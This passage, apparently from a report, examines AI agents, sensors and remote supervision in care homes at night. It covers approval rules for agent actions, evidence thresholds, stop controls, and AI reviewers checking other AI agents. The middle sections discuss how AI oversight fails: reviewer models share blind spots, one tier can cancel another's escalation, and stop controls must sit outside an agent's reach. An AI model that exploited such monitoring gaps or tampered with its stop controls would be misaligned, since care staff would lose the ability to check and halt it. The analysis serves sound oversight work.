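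| Action | Can someone undo it? | Worst result of a wrong action | Time to decide | In the room | On site | Remote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a worker to a resident | Yes | A wasted visit | Seconds | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Ring an ambulance | Mostly | A wasted journey and a frightened resident | Minutes | Asks | Asks, then acts after two minutes | Acts |
| Tell a relative about a fall | No | Lost privacy and trust | Hours | Asks the resident | Asks the resident | Asks the resident |
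| Draft a medication entry | Yes | Time spent correcting it | Hours | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Mark a dose as "given" | Only until the next dose is due | A missed dose | Hours | Asks | Asks | Barred |
| Release a late dose | Not once swallowed | An overdose | Minutes to hours | Asks | Asks | Acts until the pharmacist's cut-off |
| Delete an allergy from the record | Only if someone notices | A fatal reaction | Days | Barred | Barred | Barred |
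| Book a relief worker for an empty shift | Yes, for a fee | Wasted wages | An hour | Asks | Asks, then acts after 15 minutes | Acts once a night |
| Send away the only medicines-trained worker | Not quickly | Nobody can give medicines | Minutes | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Calling a worker doesn't need approval anywhere, because the approver would usually have to visit the resident before deciding, so requiring approval would rarely save a visit. If only one call in 20 is for a resident in trouble and each unnecessary visit takes five minutes, staff spend 95 minutes on unnecessary visits for each resident in trouble they reach. That is reasonable unless the calls come so often that staff stop responding.

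A worker's presence should change whether an action needs approval only if she can see what the decision depends on. A carer at the bedside can tell whether a resident is breathing normally, so the AI companion should ask her before calling an ambulance. When a resident lives alone and no one is there to check, the companion should call the ambulance first and tell the on-call worker afterwards.

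The provider should set limits through the software's access permissions rather than its instructions. IMDA prefers such fixed controls for riskier actions because an agent may not follow an instruction every time. AI-Care's assistant, for example, can read allergy records but not change them. Approvals should also expire. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding assistant reads files without asking, but permission to edit them lasts only one session. A care home could let permission to book agency staff expire at the end of each shift.

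### Autonomy that an agent earns

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, lists human oversight among ten principles for AI agents. People can't approve every step of a long task, so under this principle they make decisions at set intervention points. The organisation chooses these points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Between those points, people can watch the agent live, review its actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help check them. As the agent proves reliable, the organisation can require fewer approvals.

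In a batch review, a person judges a group of actions together, such as a week's rota changes on Monday morning, and can notice patterns they could miss when approving actions one at a time. This suits actions that can wait or be reversed, but not giving medication, which can't be undone once the resident has swallowed the dose.

The principle is based mainly on company practice and government guidance, not on studies of harm prevented, and it includes no numerical threshold for an agent's reliability. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, because a very low override rate may mean that they approve everything. But the rate would also be low if the agent were reliable. If the night worker approves 180 entries and rejects none, the home can't tell from her approvals whether the agent was right or she was tired. It needs to compare the entries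 with other evidence, such as a tablet count, before it gives the agent more freedom.

Utah is testing Doctronic, a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions, with less doctor review at each stage. It covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the plan Healthesystems describes, a doctor reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead reports a threshold of 250 renewals for each category of medicine, followed by checks on 10% of later renewals.

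After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But a doctor was authorising every prescription, so this result reflects the chatbot and a doctor working together. Their disagreements are better evidence of how the chatbot would perform alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that, in the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analysed by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

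Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be halted. Doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, but the company expected to move to full automation soon.

### How long proof takes

A clean record is weaker evidence about rare events than it seems. If every trial has the same independent chance *p* of a serious event, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials with no such event, the true rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

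For example, if 250 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A Doctronic founder told Fortune that tens of thousands of people might use the service in its first year, and 1.2% of 20,000 is 240 people. If the next 1,000 patients also had no serious events, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 of 20,000 people.

A single care home collects evidence much more slowly for some actions than for others. The frequencies in this table are illustrative.

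| What the provider wants to show | Trials needed with no failure | Time in one home |
|---|---|---|
| The companion misses fewer than 1 in 10 residents who set out for the door | 30 | Two and a half years, at one a month |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 medication entries are false | 3,000 | 17 nights, plus 100 hours of checking |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 rota changes leave the home without a needed skill | 3,000 | More than eight years, at one a night |

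The home can therefore test its recording agent within a month if it pays for the checking. An agent that gets 1 entry in 200 wrong would probably fail the test within two nights. The home can't prove much about its scheduler from its own experience, however long it waits. The developer will change the software many times in eight years, and each significant update restarts the count.

A chain of 20 homes could collect 3,000 rota changes in 150 nights. However, the rule assumes independent trials, and homes that share software can fail together. Changes made on ordinary nights are also weak evidence of how the scheduler will perform when snow keeps half the staff away.

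Staged tests are faster. Staff could act out 30 night-time departures in an afternoon, using residents' real words, and count how many the companion misses. Staff acting in the afternoon speak more clearly and loudly than a half-asleep resident, so a good score would be necessary but not sufficient. The home could also count near misses, such as nights when a skill rule blocked the scheduler from changing the rota, because these happen more often than harm.

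A home could reasonably let the system do more without approval, one action at a time, starting with actions that someone can undo. For example, it might let the system book relief workers without asking after the manager has properly checked its proposals for three months. The permission should return to "asks" after a serious error or a major update. The barred actions should stay barred, because no home will ever collect a long enough track record to justify allowing them. The provider would also gain little, since an action such as deleting an allergy from a resident's record can wait for two trained workers.

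### Stopping and calling a person

Park and Newbold point out that Toyota's stop-and-call rule also affected staffing, because one worker could safely tend many machines that stopped themselves. AI agents tend to keep working between checks. Park and Newbold want them to stop and call a nurse, but don't specify what should trigger the stop, who should respond, or what authority that person needs to halt a system midway.

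Stopping an AI system can prevent further errors, but residents, unlike unfinished parts in a factory, can't always wait for it to restart. If a companion device stops responding, a frightened resident may keep talking to it without getting help. If a scheduler stops, tomorrow's shift may have no staff. A safe stopped state must therefore keep some functions running. The following proposals are reasoned from the example home, and nobody has tested them.

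| System | What stops | What keeps working | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Conversation and messages to relatives | The call bell, a simple help button and a recorded notice that the companion is off | Both night workers, with the room number |
| Recording agent | All writing to the medication record | The list of medicines due, and entry by hand | Whoever gives medicines next |
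| Scheduling system | All new changes | The last safe rota and a list of unfilled shifts | The shift leader and the on-call manager |

Stopping a system doesn't correct the errors it made before anyone noticed the fault. If the recording agent halts at 3 a.m. and the last tablet count that matched its entries was at 11 p.m., every entry it made after 11 p.m. should be marked "unverified". Deleting those entries would risk double doses, because many of them record doses that were given.

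The rule that no worker leaves until her replacement is in the building also makes the scheduler safe to interrupt, because a failure halfway through a swap leaves the home with one extra worker.

Staff also can't rely on an agent to notice its own failure. The Austrian system that wrote a care report without a transcript gave no sign that anything was missing. A separate device could check for a signal from each companion every minute and alert staff after two missed signals. The Singapore Consensus similarly recommends stop controls that operate outside the agent's own reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. In the care home, either night worker should be able to use these controls without ringing the manager, but the system should stay off until someone knows why it failed.

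Toyota's arrangement worked only if the machines didn't all stop at once. If 30 bedrooms have AI companions and each companion stops once a month, staff deal with about one stop a night. But a network failure would stop all 30 together, and two workers would need a list showing which residents to visit first.

### AI agents that check other agents

Software could take over some of the reviewing that tired people do badly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system in which language models review medical cases the way a nurse, a doctor and a specialist might:

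1. A recruiting agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist.
2. A routing agent assigns these roles to tiers. Tier 1 screens the case with up to three agents, tier 2 gives a specialist review with up to two, and tier 3 is a single expert for complex or critical cases.
3. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate.
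4. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case goes to the next tier. That tier can accept it or send it back with feedback.
5. A final agent weighs all the opinions and writes a decision. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

The roles come from written instructions to general-purpose models, not from separate medical training.

Requests for a clinician mostly came in cases that the agents rated as high or critical risk, often with high confidence. This could catch some of the confident mistakes that an uncertainty filter misses. The accept-or-reject step is riskier, because tier 3 rejected about 30% of the cases that tier 2 tried to escalate. A care home shouldn't let one AI system cancel another's request for help.

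Kim and colleagues tested the system on five sets of benchmark questions. These are the results on four of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, where higher is better:

| Test | One model, no examples | Best rival method | Tiered oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable answers to difficult medical requests | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
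| Triage choices that match a stated ethical aim | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| Resistance to harmful requests paired with images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The gains on triage and difficult requests are worthwhile, but the 0.7-point lead on multiple-choice questions is smaller than the margin of error. The fifth test concerns unethical requests, and the paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on it is good. The inconsistency matters because Kim and colleagues relied on that test for their finding that the system's performance drops most when its tier 1 agents are removed.

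Six doctors also worked through 20 triage cases and reviewed the system's reasoning. The system got eight cases right on its own and 12 after the doctors gave feedback, which corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. The doctors' own answers were right 51.8% of the time on average. They agreed moderately on when the system needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether its recommendations were appropriate. Twenty cases are too few to show how often a clinician's feedback would help.

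### Do the reviewers share blind spots?

One objection is that similar models make similar mistakes, so a second model may approve the error it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues accept that their agents could make correlated errors, especially if they run on the same model.

There is good evidence that different models make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or design, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

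The usual reply is to use a reviewer from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether fixed claims were true. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

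The arithmetic explains why. If two reviewers miss false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Diversity reduces only the part of the formula that contains *ρ*. The recording agent in the earlier example makes 27 false entries a month. Suppose each AI reviewer would miss 20% of them, and an entry goes through only if every reviewer accepts it:

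| Reviewers | Share missed | False entries left per month |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 5.4 |
| Two from the same family (*ρ* = 0.36) | 9.8% | 2.6 |
| Two from different families (*ρ* = 0.26) | 8.2% | 2.2 |
| Two from the same family, each missing only 10% | 4.2% | 1.1 |

A second reviewer is useful even if it resembles the first, so similarity between reviewers is not a reason to reject AI review. But improving the reviewers' accuracy helps more than increasing the differences between them.

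Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't need a human to supply the correct answers. A reviewer judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "she took the tablet" and "she did not take the tablet". If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. The check can't detect a reviewer that is consistently wrong, such as one that always accepts the corridor conversation as proof that she took the tablet.

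In that case the problem is the evidence rather than the model. Two reviewer models from different companies cannot tell that the tablet is still in the trolley if both read only the same transcript. A provider that can afford only one extra check should usually add another source of evidence rather than a second model.

Kim and colleagues tested their system on written cases and images, with no residents, live medication records or rotas. It took about 19 seconds per case in one set of runs, compared with under four seconds for a single model. That is quick enough for a rota change but too slow for a companion that has to raise an alarm within a few seconds. The experiment also had doctors ready to answer when the system referred a case to a clinician, while the example home has none at 2 a.m.

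## Alerts, remote supervision and who comes

A fall sensor can raise an alert, but it can't lift a resident off the floor. Whether someone comes to help her depends only partly on how accurately the sensor detects falls.

### From sensor to bedside

Min and Min divide the chain into five functions. Sensing captures what happens in the room, and inference turns it into an alert. In verification, a person works out what the alert means for this particular resident. Response gets someone to the resident, and learning uses missed falls and false alarms to improve the system. Their worked example is a fall detector that recognises falls accurately but still protects nobody. The table follows that example and adapts the indicators they suggest.

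| Function | How it can fail | What a home could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The resident takes the device off, or falls where the sensor can't see | Hours of usable data from each room |
| Inference | A model misreads the movements of frail people | Missed falls and false alarms among the home's own residents |
| Verification | A worker accepts the alert without thinking, or dismisses it after many false ones | Share of alerts that reach the designated verifier in time |
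| Response | Nobody knows whose job it is to go | Minutes to the bedside, and alerts that nobody took |
| Learning | The same false alarm returns every night | Faults that recur after somebody reported them |

Min and Min advise against combining the indicators into one score because that would hide which function is failing. They developed the framework from one author's experience overseeing AI projects in hospitals and long-term care, and they present it as a proposal for others to test.

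A resident can be unsafe even when a sensor sends no alert. For *To Have One Extra Eye*, Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 staff about a Swedish nursing home with 32 flats, where wall sensors send alerts to workers' phones. Workers check in when they enter a flat so that their own movements don't trigger the alarm, and if they forget to check out when they leave, the alarm stays off. The sensors also had blind spots. Staff once had to go and look for a resident they had lost sight of while he was busy with his fridge.

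Alerts can also come late. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* (Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent, 2025) describes a study of bed sensors in three Canadian homes. At one of them, every sensor sent an update each minute, which overloaded the Wi-Fi and delayed the alerts. Cleaners who moved beds also knocked sensors out of position. In the staff survey, 76% said the sensors made their work more efficient, but only 54% trusted the notifications.

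A worker who can get to the room should usually be the one designated to verify a possible fall, since checking the alert will often require going there anyway. The home also has to assign each check to a specific worker. In the four American nursing homes that Ali and Li (2020) describe in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, managers expected all staff to answer call lights, but the researchers often saw licensed practical nurses walk past without answering. The example home could send each alert to one worker and pass it to her colleague if she hasn't accepted it within 30 seconds.

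### How many alerts are real

Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. How fast it sets in probably depends on how often an alert turns out to be real:

share of alerts that are real = falls detected ÷ (falls detected + false alarms)

If the 60 residents each fell 1.5 times a year, the sensors detected 95% of falls, and there were six false alarms a night, about one alert in 27 would be real. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives a higher fall rate of 1.7 per resident a year, at which about one alert in 24 would be real.

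Both figures are too generous, because they compare a full day's falls with one night's false alarms. If a third of falls happen during an eight-hour night, the home has 34 night falls a year, the sensors detect about 32 of them, and one alert in 69 is real.

Six false alarms a night is also an optimistic assumption, since it allows each resident only one every ten nights. This table keeps the other figures the same and assumes that a worker spends five minutes on each false alarm:

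| False alarms a night | Alerts that are real | Staff time on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 69 | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 1 in 340 | 2.5 hours |
| 60 | 1 in 680 | 5 hours |

At one false alarm per resident per night, the two workers would spend almost a third of their combined 16 hours on them.

Laboratory results don't show for certain which row a home will be in. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (a 2026 scoping review) lists prototypes that researchers tested on simulated falls, one with seven participants. The infrared sensor in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor* recognised every period of lying that lasted at least 20 seconds. It also produced about 100 false alerts for each hour that people were not lying down, mainly because it waited only a fifth of a second before raising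 an alert. A longer wait would remove many of these.

Reducing false alarms may protect residents more than improving detection. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch about one more night fall a year in the example home. If false alarms led workers to ignore one alert in ten, about three detected falls a year would get no prompt response.

Most of the research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and reports that over 80% of alarms need no action. According to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. Care homes have fewer devices, but staff also silence alarms there. Ali and Li found a call console that staff had muted in one unit of a nursing home, and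 another that somebody had covered with a file.

Staff can reduce false alarms by adjusting the settings for each resident. Workers in the Swedish home set too many alarms at first, and one resident triggered hers by sitting up to scratch her back. False alarms became less frequent as the workers learned to tune the system. The previous system, which used floor alarms, was worse. It could send staff into the same flat ten times in an hour, and those visits annoyed residents and sometimes led to falls.

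Staff who tune a bed alarm have to balance early warnings against false ones. Pressure sensors often raise the alarm only once a patient is out of bed, when there is little time to reach her. *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System* describes a hospital mattress that signals when a patient sits up, when she moves to the edge and when she gets out. Staff choose which patients need the early signals. The hospital had fewer falls with this system, although the study was not randomised. A care home could use the early signals for the few residents who can't stand safely, and leave them off for people who sit up at night and lie down again.

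### How long residents wait

Ali and Li timed 201 call lights in a 300-bed public nursing home in New York State. The average response took nine minutes, and about half took longer than the home's five-minute target. Staff cancelled 20 of the calls and asked the resident to wait, and in about 3% of cases they forgot to come back. In 15 cases the staff learned of the call from the resident herself, sometimes because she had got up and gone to her door to shout for help.

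These figures probably overstate the usual wait. The researchers chose this home partly because families had complained about slow responses, and they timed calls around meals, when demand was highest. *Rethinking Middle Management in Residential Aged Care* reports a shorter average wait for call bells of 260 seconds, which fell to 246 after a change in management structure, though the drop was not statistically significant. But there are fewer staff at night, and an average of four minutes can include some very long waits.

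An automatic log can make the response look better than it is. It would count the 20 cancelled calls as answered, though nobody had helped the resident yet. Managers in the New York study were considering a system that recorded response times to reassure families. A home should instead count the minutes until a worker confirms she has helped the resident, and check some of those confirmations with residents.

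With two workers on shift, the wait also depends on whether either can leave what she is doing. If each spends 40% of the night with a resident she can't leave, and their tasks are unrelated, both are unavailable 16% of the time. Lifting a resident with a hoist can occupy both workers at once, so the true figure is higher. An alert system can't shorten this part of the wait, but the provider could by adding a third worker or having someone nearby on call.

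### Trials of night monitoring

Richardson, Ehn and colleagues (2021), in *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations and its effects on health*, looked for studies that compared digital monitoring at night with ordinary care. They found five, all with a high or critical risk of bias. Two of the five followed the same 53 people with dementia, so they share a row here:

| Setting | Size and length | Result |
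|---|---|---|
| US nursing homes | 92 residents, 15 months | No difference in injuries, better mood |
| US private homes | 53 people with dementia and their family carers, 12 months | No clear reduction in dangerous events, and carers slept no better |
| Norwegian care institution | 20 employees, 9 months | 75% said their work had become more effective |
| Norwegian private homes | Nine older people and their care staff, 9 months | Lower care costs, apparently by 15%, but no lighter workload |

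The trial in private homes recorded only nine dangerous events, too few to draw much of a conclusion. In the nursing-home trial, residents' mood improved because the monitoring led staff to give them more direct care. A nursing home that uses monitoring to reduce staff contact with residents shouldn't expect the same benefit.

The same nursing-home trial appears in *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review of hospitals and long-term care. The trial had 1.6 fewer falls a month with monitoring, the only significant benefit among nine studies that counted falls. One other study estimated 44% fewer injuries from falls and another estimated 60% more, but chance could explain either result. Bed-exit alarms have existed for more than 40 years, and *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* (2026)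 still describes the evidence that they prevent falls as limited.

The newer studies mostly report what staff think. In the Swedish interviews, care workers described calmer shifts and residents who seemed to sleep better, but only four of the 21 had worked night shifts. In the Canadian study, 76% of survey respondents worked at the home where the sensors had been most successful. Another of the three homes tried the sensors for one month with little support and no longer had them afterwards. Neither study measured falls. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care*, Mileski, Mendoza Torres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 articles on AI in nursing homes and rated none at the top level of evidence, which requires a randomised experiment.

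British policy has relied on weaker evidence. The Department of Health and Social Care cites two case studies when it recommends night-time sensors, and the headline of one reports an 84% cut in falls. A case study of one home can't show how many falls would have happened without the sensors. Homes may also buy sensors after an unusually bad few months, and falls would then probably decrease even if the sensors did nothing.

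The other case study comes from WCS Care, an English care provider. In *PD210 Sustainable Innovation In UK Care Homes*, Nguyen, Wark and colleagues (2025) used interviews and observation to assess acoustic monitoring in four WCS Care homes. They concluded that it can identify residents who are active at night and so may reduce the risk of falls, but that it can't predict or prevent falls. The government had already proposed that 20% of care homes introduce such systems by March 2024.

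### Cameras watched from elsewhere

In some Swedish municipalities, a remote worker checks on people at home by camera instead of someone visiting in person. Herrljunga kommun (2021) describes a service where a contractor watches the camera and the municipality's home care staff make any in-person visits. The camera works only at agreed times and doesn't record. It has no sound, so the watcher can't ask the person whether she is all right.

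According to Lerums kommun, a watcher who can't see the person looks again after 20 minutes. If the person is still out of view, or something has happened to them, the night home care team goes to their home.

Suppose a woman is checked remotely at midnight and 4:00 a.m., and she falls in her bathroom at 12:10. At 4:00 the watcher sees an empty bed, and at 4:20 it is still empty, so the watcher sends a team. If the team needs 30 minutes to drive there, it reaches her at 4:50, four hours and 40 minutes after her fall. A worker visiting in person at 4:00 would have found her 50 minutes sooner, but might also have woken her on every ordinary night. In either case, most of the delay comes from the gap between checks.

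Lerum lets people choose between a camera and a visit for each check. This woman could have a camera check at midnight, when she is normally asleep, and a visit at four if she often gets up around then.

People who use such services seem to like them. A trial of webcam checks began in three Swedish municipalities in 2011, and FoU i Väst/GR, one of the two research units that evaluated it, reported good results for users, relatives, staff and municipal budgets. *Digitale tilsyn kan skape trygghet i eldreomsorgen* (Eitzen and Røhne, 2022) reports that users of night cameras in Bergen and in an Oslo nursing home felt safer, as did their relatives, while staff felt less stressed and there were fewer unwanted incidents. Feeling safer matters, but it doesn't show how quickly help comes.

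Consent rules exclude many of the people who most need watching. Herrljunga requires the person's own consent and doesn't accept a relative's, a guardian's or a doctor's. In *Välfärdsteknik inom äldreomsorgen* (2023), the Swedish government proposed clearer rules on cameras and other digital technology. The resulting amendments covered only people able to make their own decisions, according to *Juridisk vägledning för välfärdsteknik*, guidance from SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions. The government left people with reduced decision-making ability to a separate inquiry.

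Providers may install monitoring technology without a resident's consent. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman (JO) took up a complaint that social services had entered a woman's care home flat and fitted an infrared sensor without her consent. The municipality had put such sensors in all its care home flats in spring 2025.

### Who must be in the building

Few rules guarantee that someone will be free to answer an alert at night. A 2024 US rule would have required nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site around the clock and a minimum number of nursing hours per resident. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) removed both requirements. According to CMS, Congress had already barred the health department from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. Older federal rules still require a licensed nurse at all hours and a registered nurse for eight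 consecutive hours a day, though a home can get a waiver. They also require enough staff to meet residents' needs but don't give a number, and England similarly requires sufficient staff without setting a ratio.

Australia requires nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site at all times, with some exemptions. Peters (2022), in *Could 'virtual nurses' be the answer to aged care staffing woes?*, wrote that around 20% of residents had no registered nurse on site overnight when parliament passed this requirement. A former head of the health department had reportedly suggested that remote nurses might help homes meet it. Peters replied that remote care would leave residents more isolated and could make it harder to attract and keep nurses. A remote nurse could advise a care worker about a resident's breathing, but someone on site would still have to turn the resident onto her side.

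Since 2021, Japan has allowed certain nursing homes to roster about a fifth fewer workers at night if they have monitoring devices for every resident and headsets for night staff. In a home with two night workers, that would leave one worker alone for about 40% of the night. She could see more from her phone than before, but if two residents fell at the same time, one would have to wait.

### Is a watched night safer than an unwatched one?

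Min and Min say that a provider deciding whether to restrict or suspend an AI system should compare it with the care that would realistically replace it, not with a world without risk. This test is sensible, and it supports the common argument that some monitoring at night must be safer than none, since staff can't be in every room and nobody would be watching without the machine.

The argument assumes that nobody would otherwise come. That is often true in a private home. Suppose a woman is alone for ten hours and can't call for help after a fall. If she is equally likely to fall at any time, she will wait five hours on average for the morning visit. In a care home, the alternative is to have two workers look into each room. At a minute a room, hourly rounds of 60 residents would take half their time and wake some residents. But a resident who fell would wait 30 minutes on average, and never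 more than an hour.

Instead of sensors or rounds, a provider could also spend the money on Action Falls, a programme of staff training and risk checklists. ARC East Midlands' *Reducing falls in care homes* reports that the programme reduced falls by 43% in a randomised trial. ARC East Midlands funded the evaluation and promotes the programme. The randomised studies of night monitoring that Richardson and colleagues reviewed had a high risk of bias and found no clear reduction in injuries or dangerous events. Sensors also serve a different purpose from training, which can prevent falls that a fall detector would only report.

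The second assumption is that alerts lead to help. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor is on and covers the right spot 95% of the time, detects 95% of the falls it covers, and gets 98% of its alerts through to a phone, and that a worker acts promptly on 80% of those. Multiplying these figures, 71% of falls would get a prompt response. A sensor that detected 99% of the falls it covers would raise this to 74%, whereas getting workers to act promptly on 90% of alerts would raise it to 80%.

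In the private home, a chain that works about 70% of the time still cuts the average wait from five hours to about two, if a responder takes 45 minutes to arrive. But this requires a responder who is on duty and can get into the home. If the monitoring centre can only ring the woman's daughter in another city, the wait may hardly change.

The argument also depends on the existing staff staying, which installing sensors doesn't guarantee. Much of the expected saving from night monitoring comes from replacing staff visits. Richardson and colleagues cite Gothenburg's estimate that it saved 71,000 kronor a year for each person who had digital monitoring at home instead of nightly visits. Staff in the Swedish nursing home described a better use of the time saved, such as sitting with residents or taking them for a walk.

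The effect of cutting rounds can be large. These figures for the example home assume that the chain works for 70% of falls, that a worker then arrives in nine minutes, as in Ali and Li's study, and that the other residents lie on the floor until the next round:

| Arrangement | Average wait after a fall |
|---|---|
| Hourly rounds, no sensors | 30 minutes |
| Sensors and hourly rounds | about 15 minutes |
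| Sensors and a round every four hours | about 42 minutes |

Adding sensors to hourly rounds halves the average wait for help after a fall. If the home then cuts the rounds to one every four hours, the average wait becomes longer than it was before the home bought the sensors. The break-even point is a round about every two hours and 40 minutes. With four-hour rounds, seven in ten residents who fall still get help sooner than they did without sensors, but the other three wait two hours on average instead of 30 minutes, and long waits on the floor are the most dangerous.

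A home with a very reliable alert chain could safely space its rounds further apart, and residents would sleep better. It should first measure how often the chain works by having staff act out falls at night without warning the workers on shift. A worker on rounds may also notice that a resident is cold or has been sick, neither of which sets off a fall detector.

Suppose the home aims to reach 90% of residents within five minutes of a fall alert, but manages only 60% over two weeks. Min and Min would blame the design rather than the workers. They suggest giving some alerts priority, redesigning the process, adding safeguards or restricting what the system does, and suspending it if necessary. The home might keep sensors only for the 15 residents most likely to fall. If false alarms are spread evenly across residents, this would cut them by three quarters, but the other 45 residents would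 need regular rounds again.

If the provider suspends the system altogether, staff must return to hourly rounds of all 60 residents that same night. Two workers can finish each round in half an hour, but if the provider has used the savings to cut the shift to one worker, she would spend the whole night walking from door to door and have no time to help anyone. Before cutting a night post, the provider should therefore run the home for several nights with the sensors off and the smaller team, keeping the second worker in the building in case the first can't cope.
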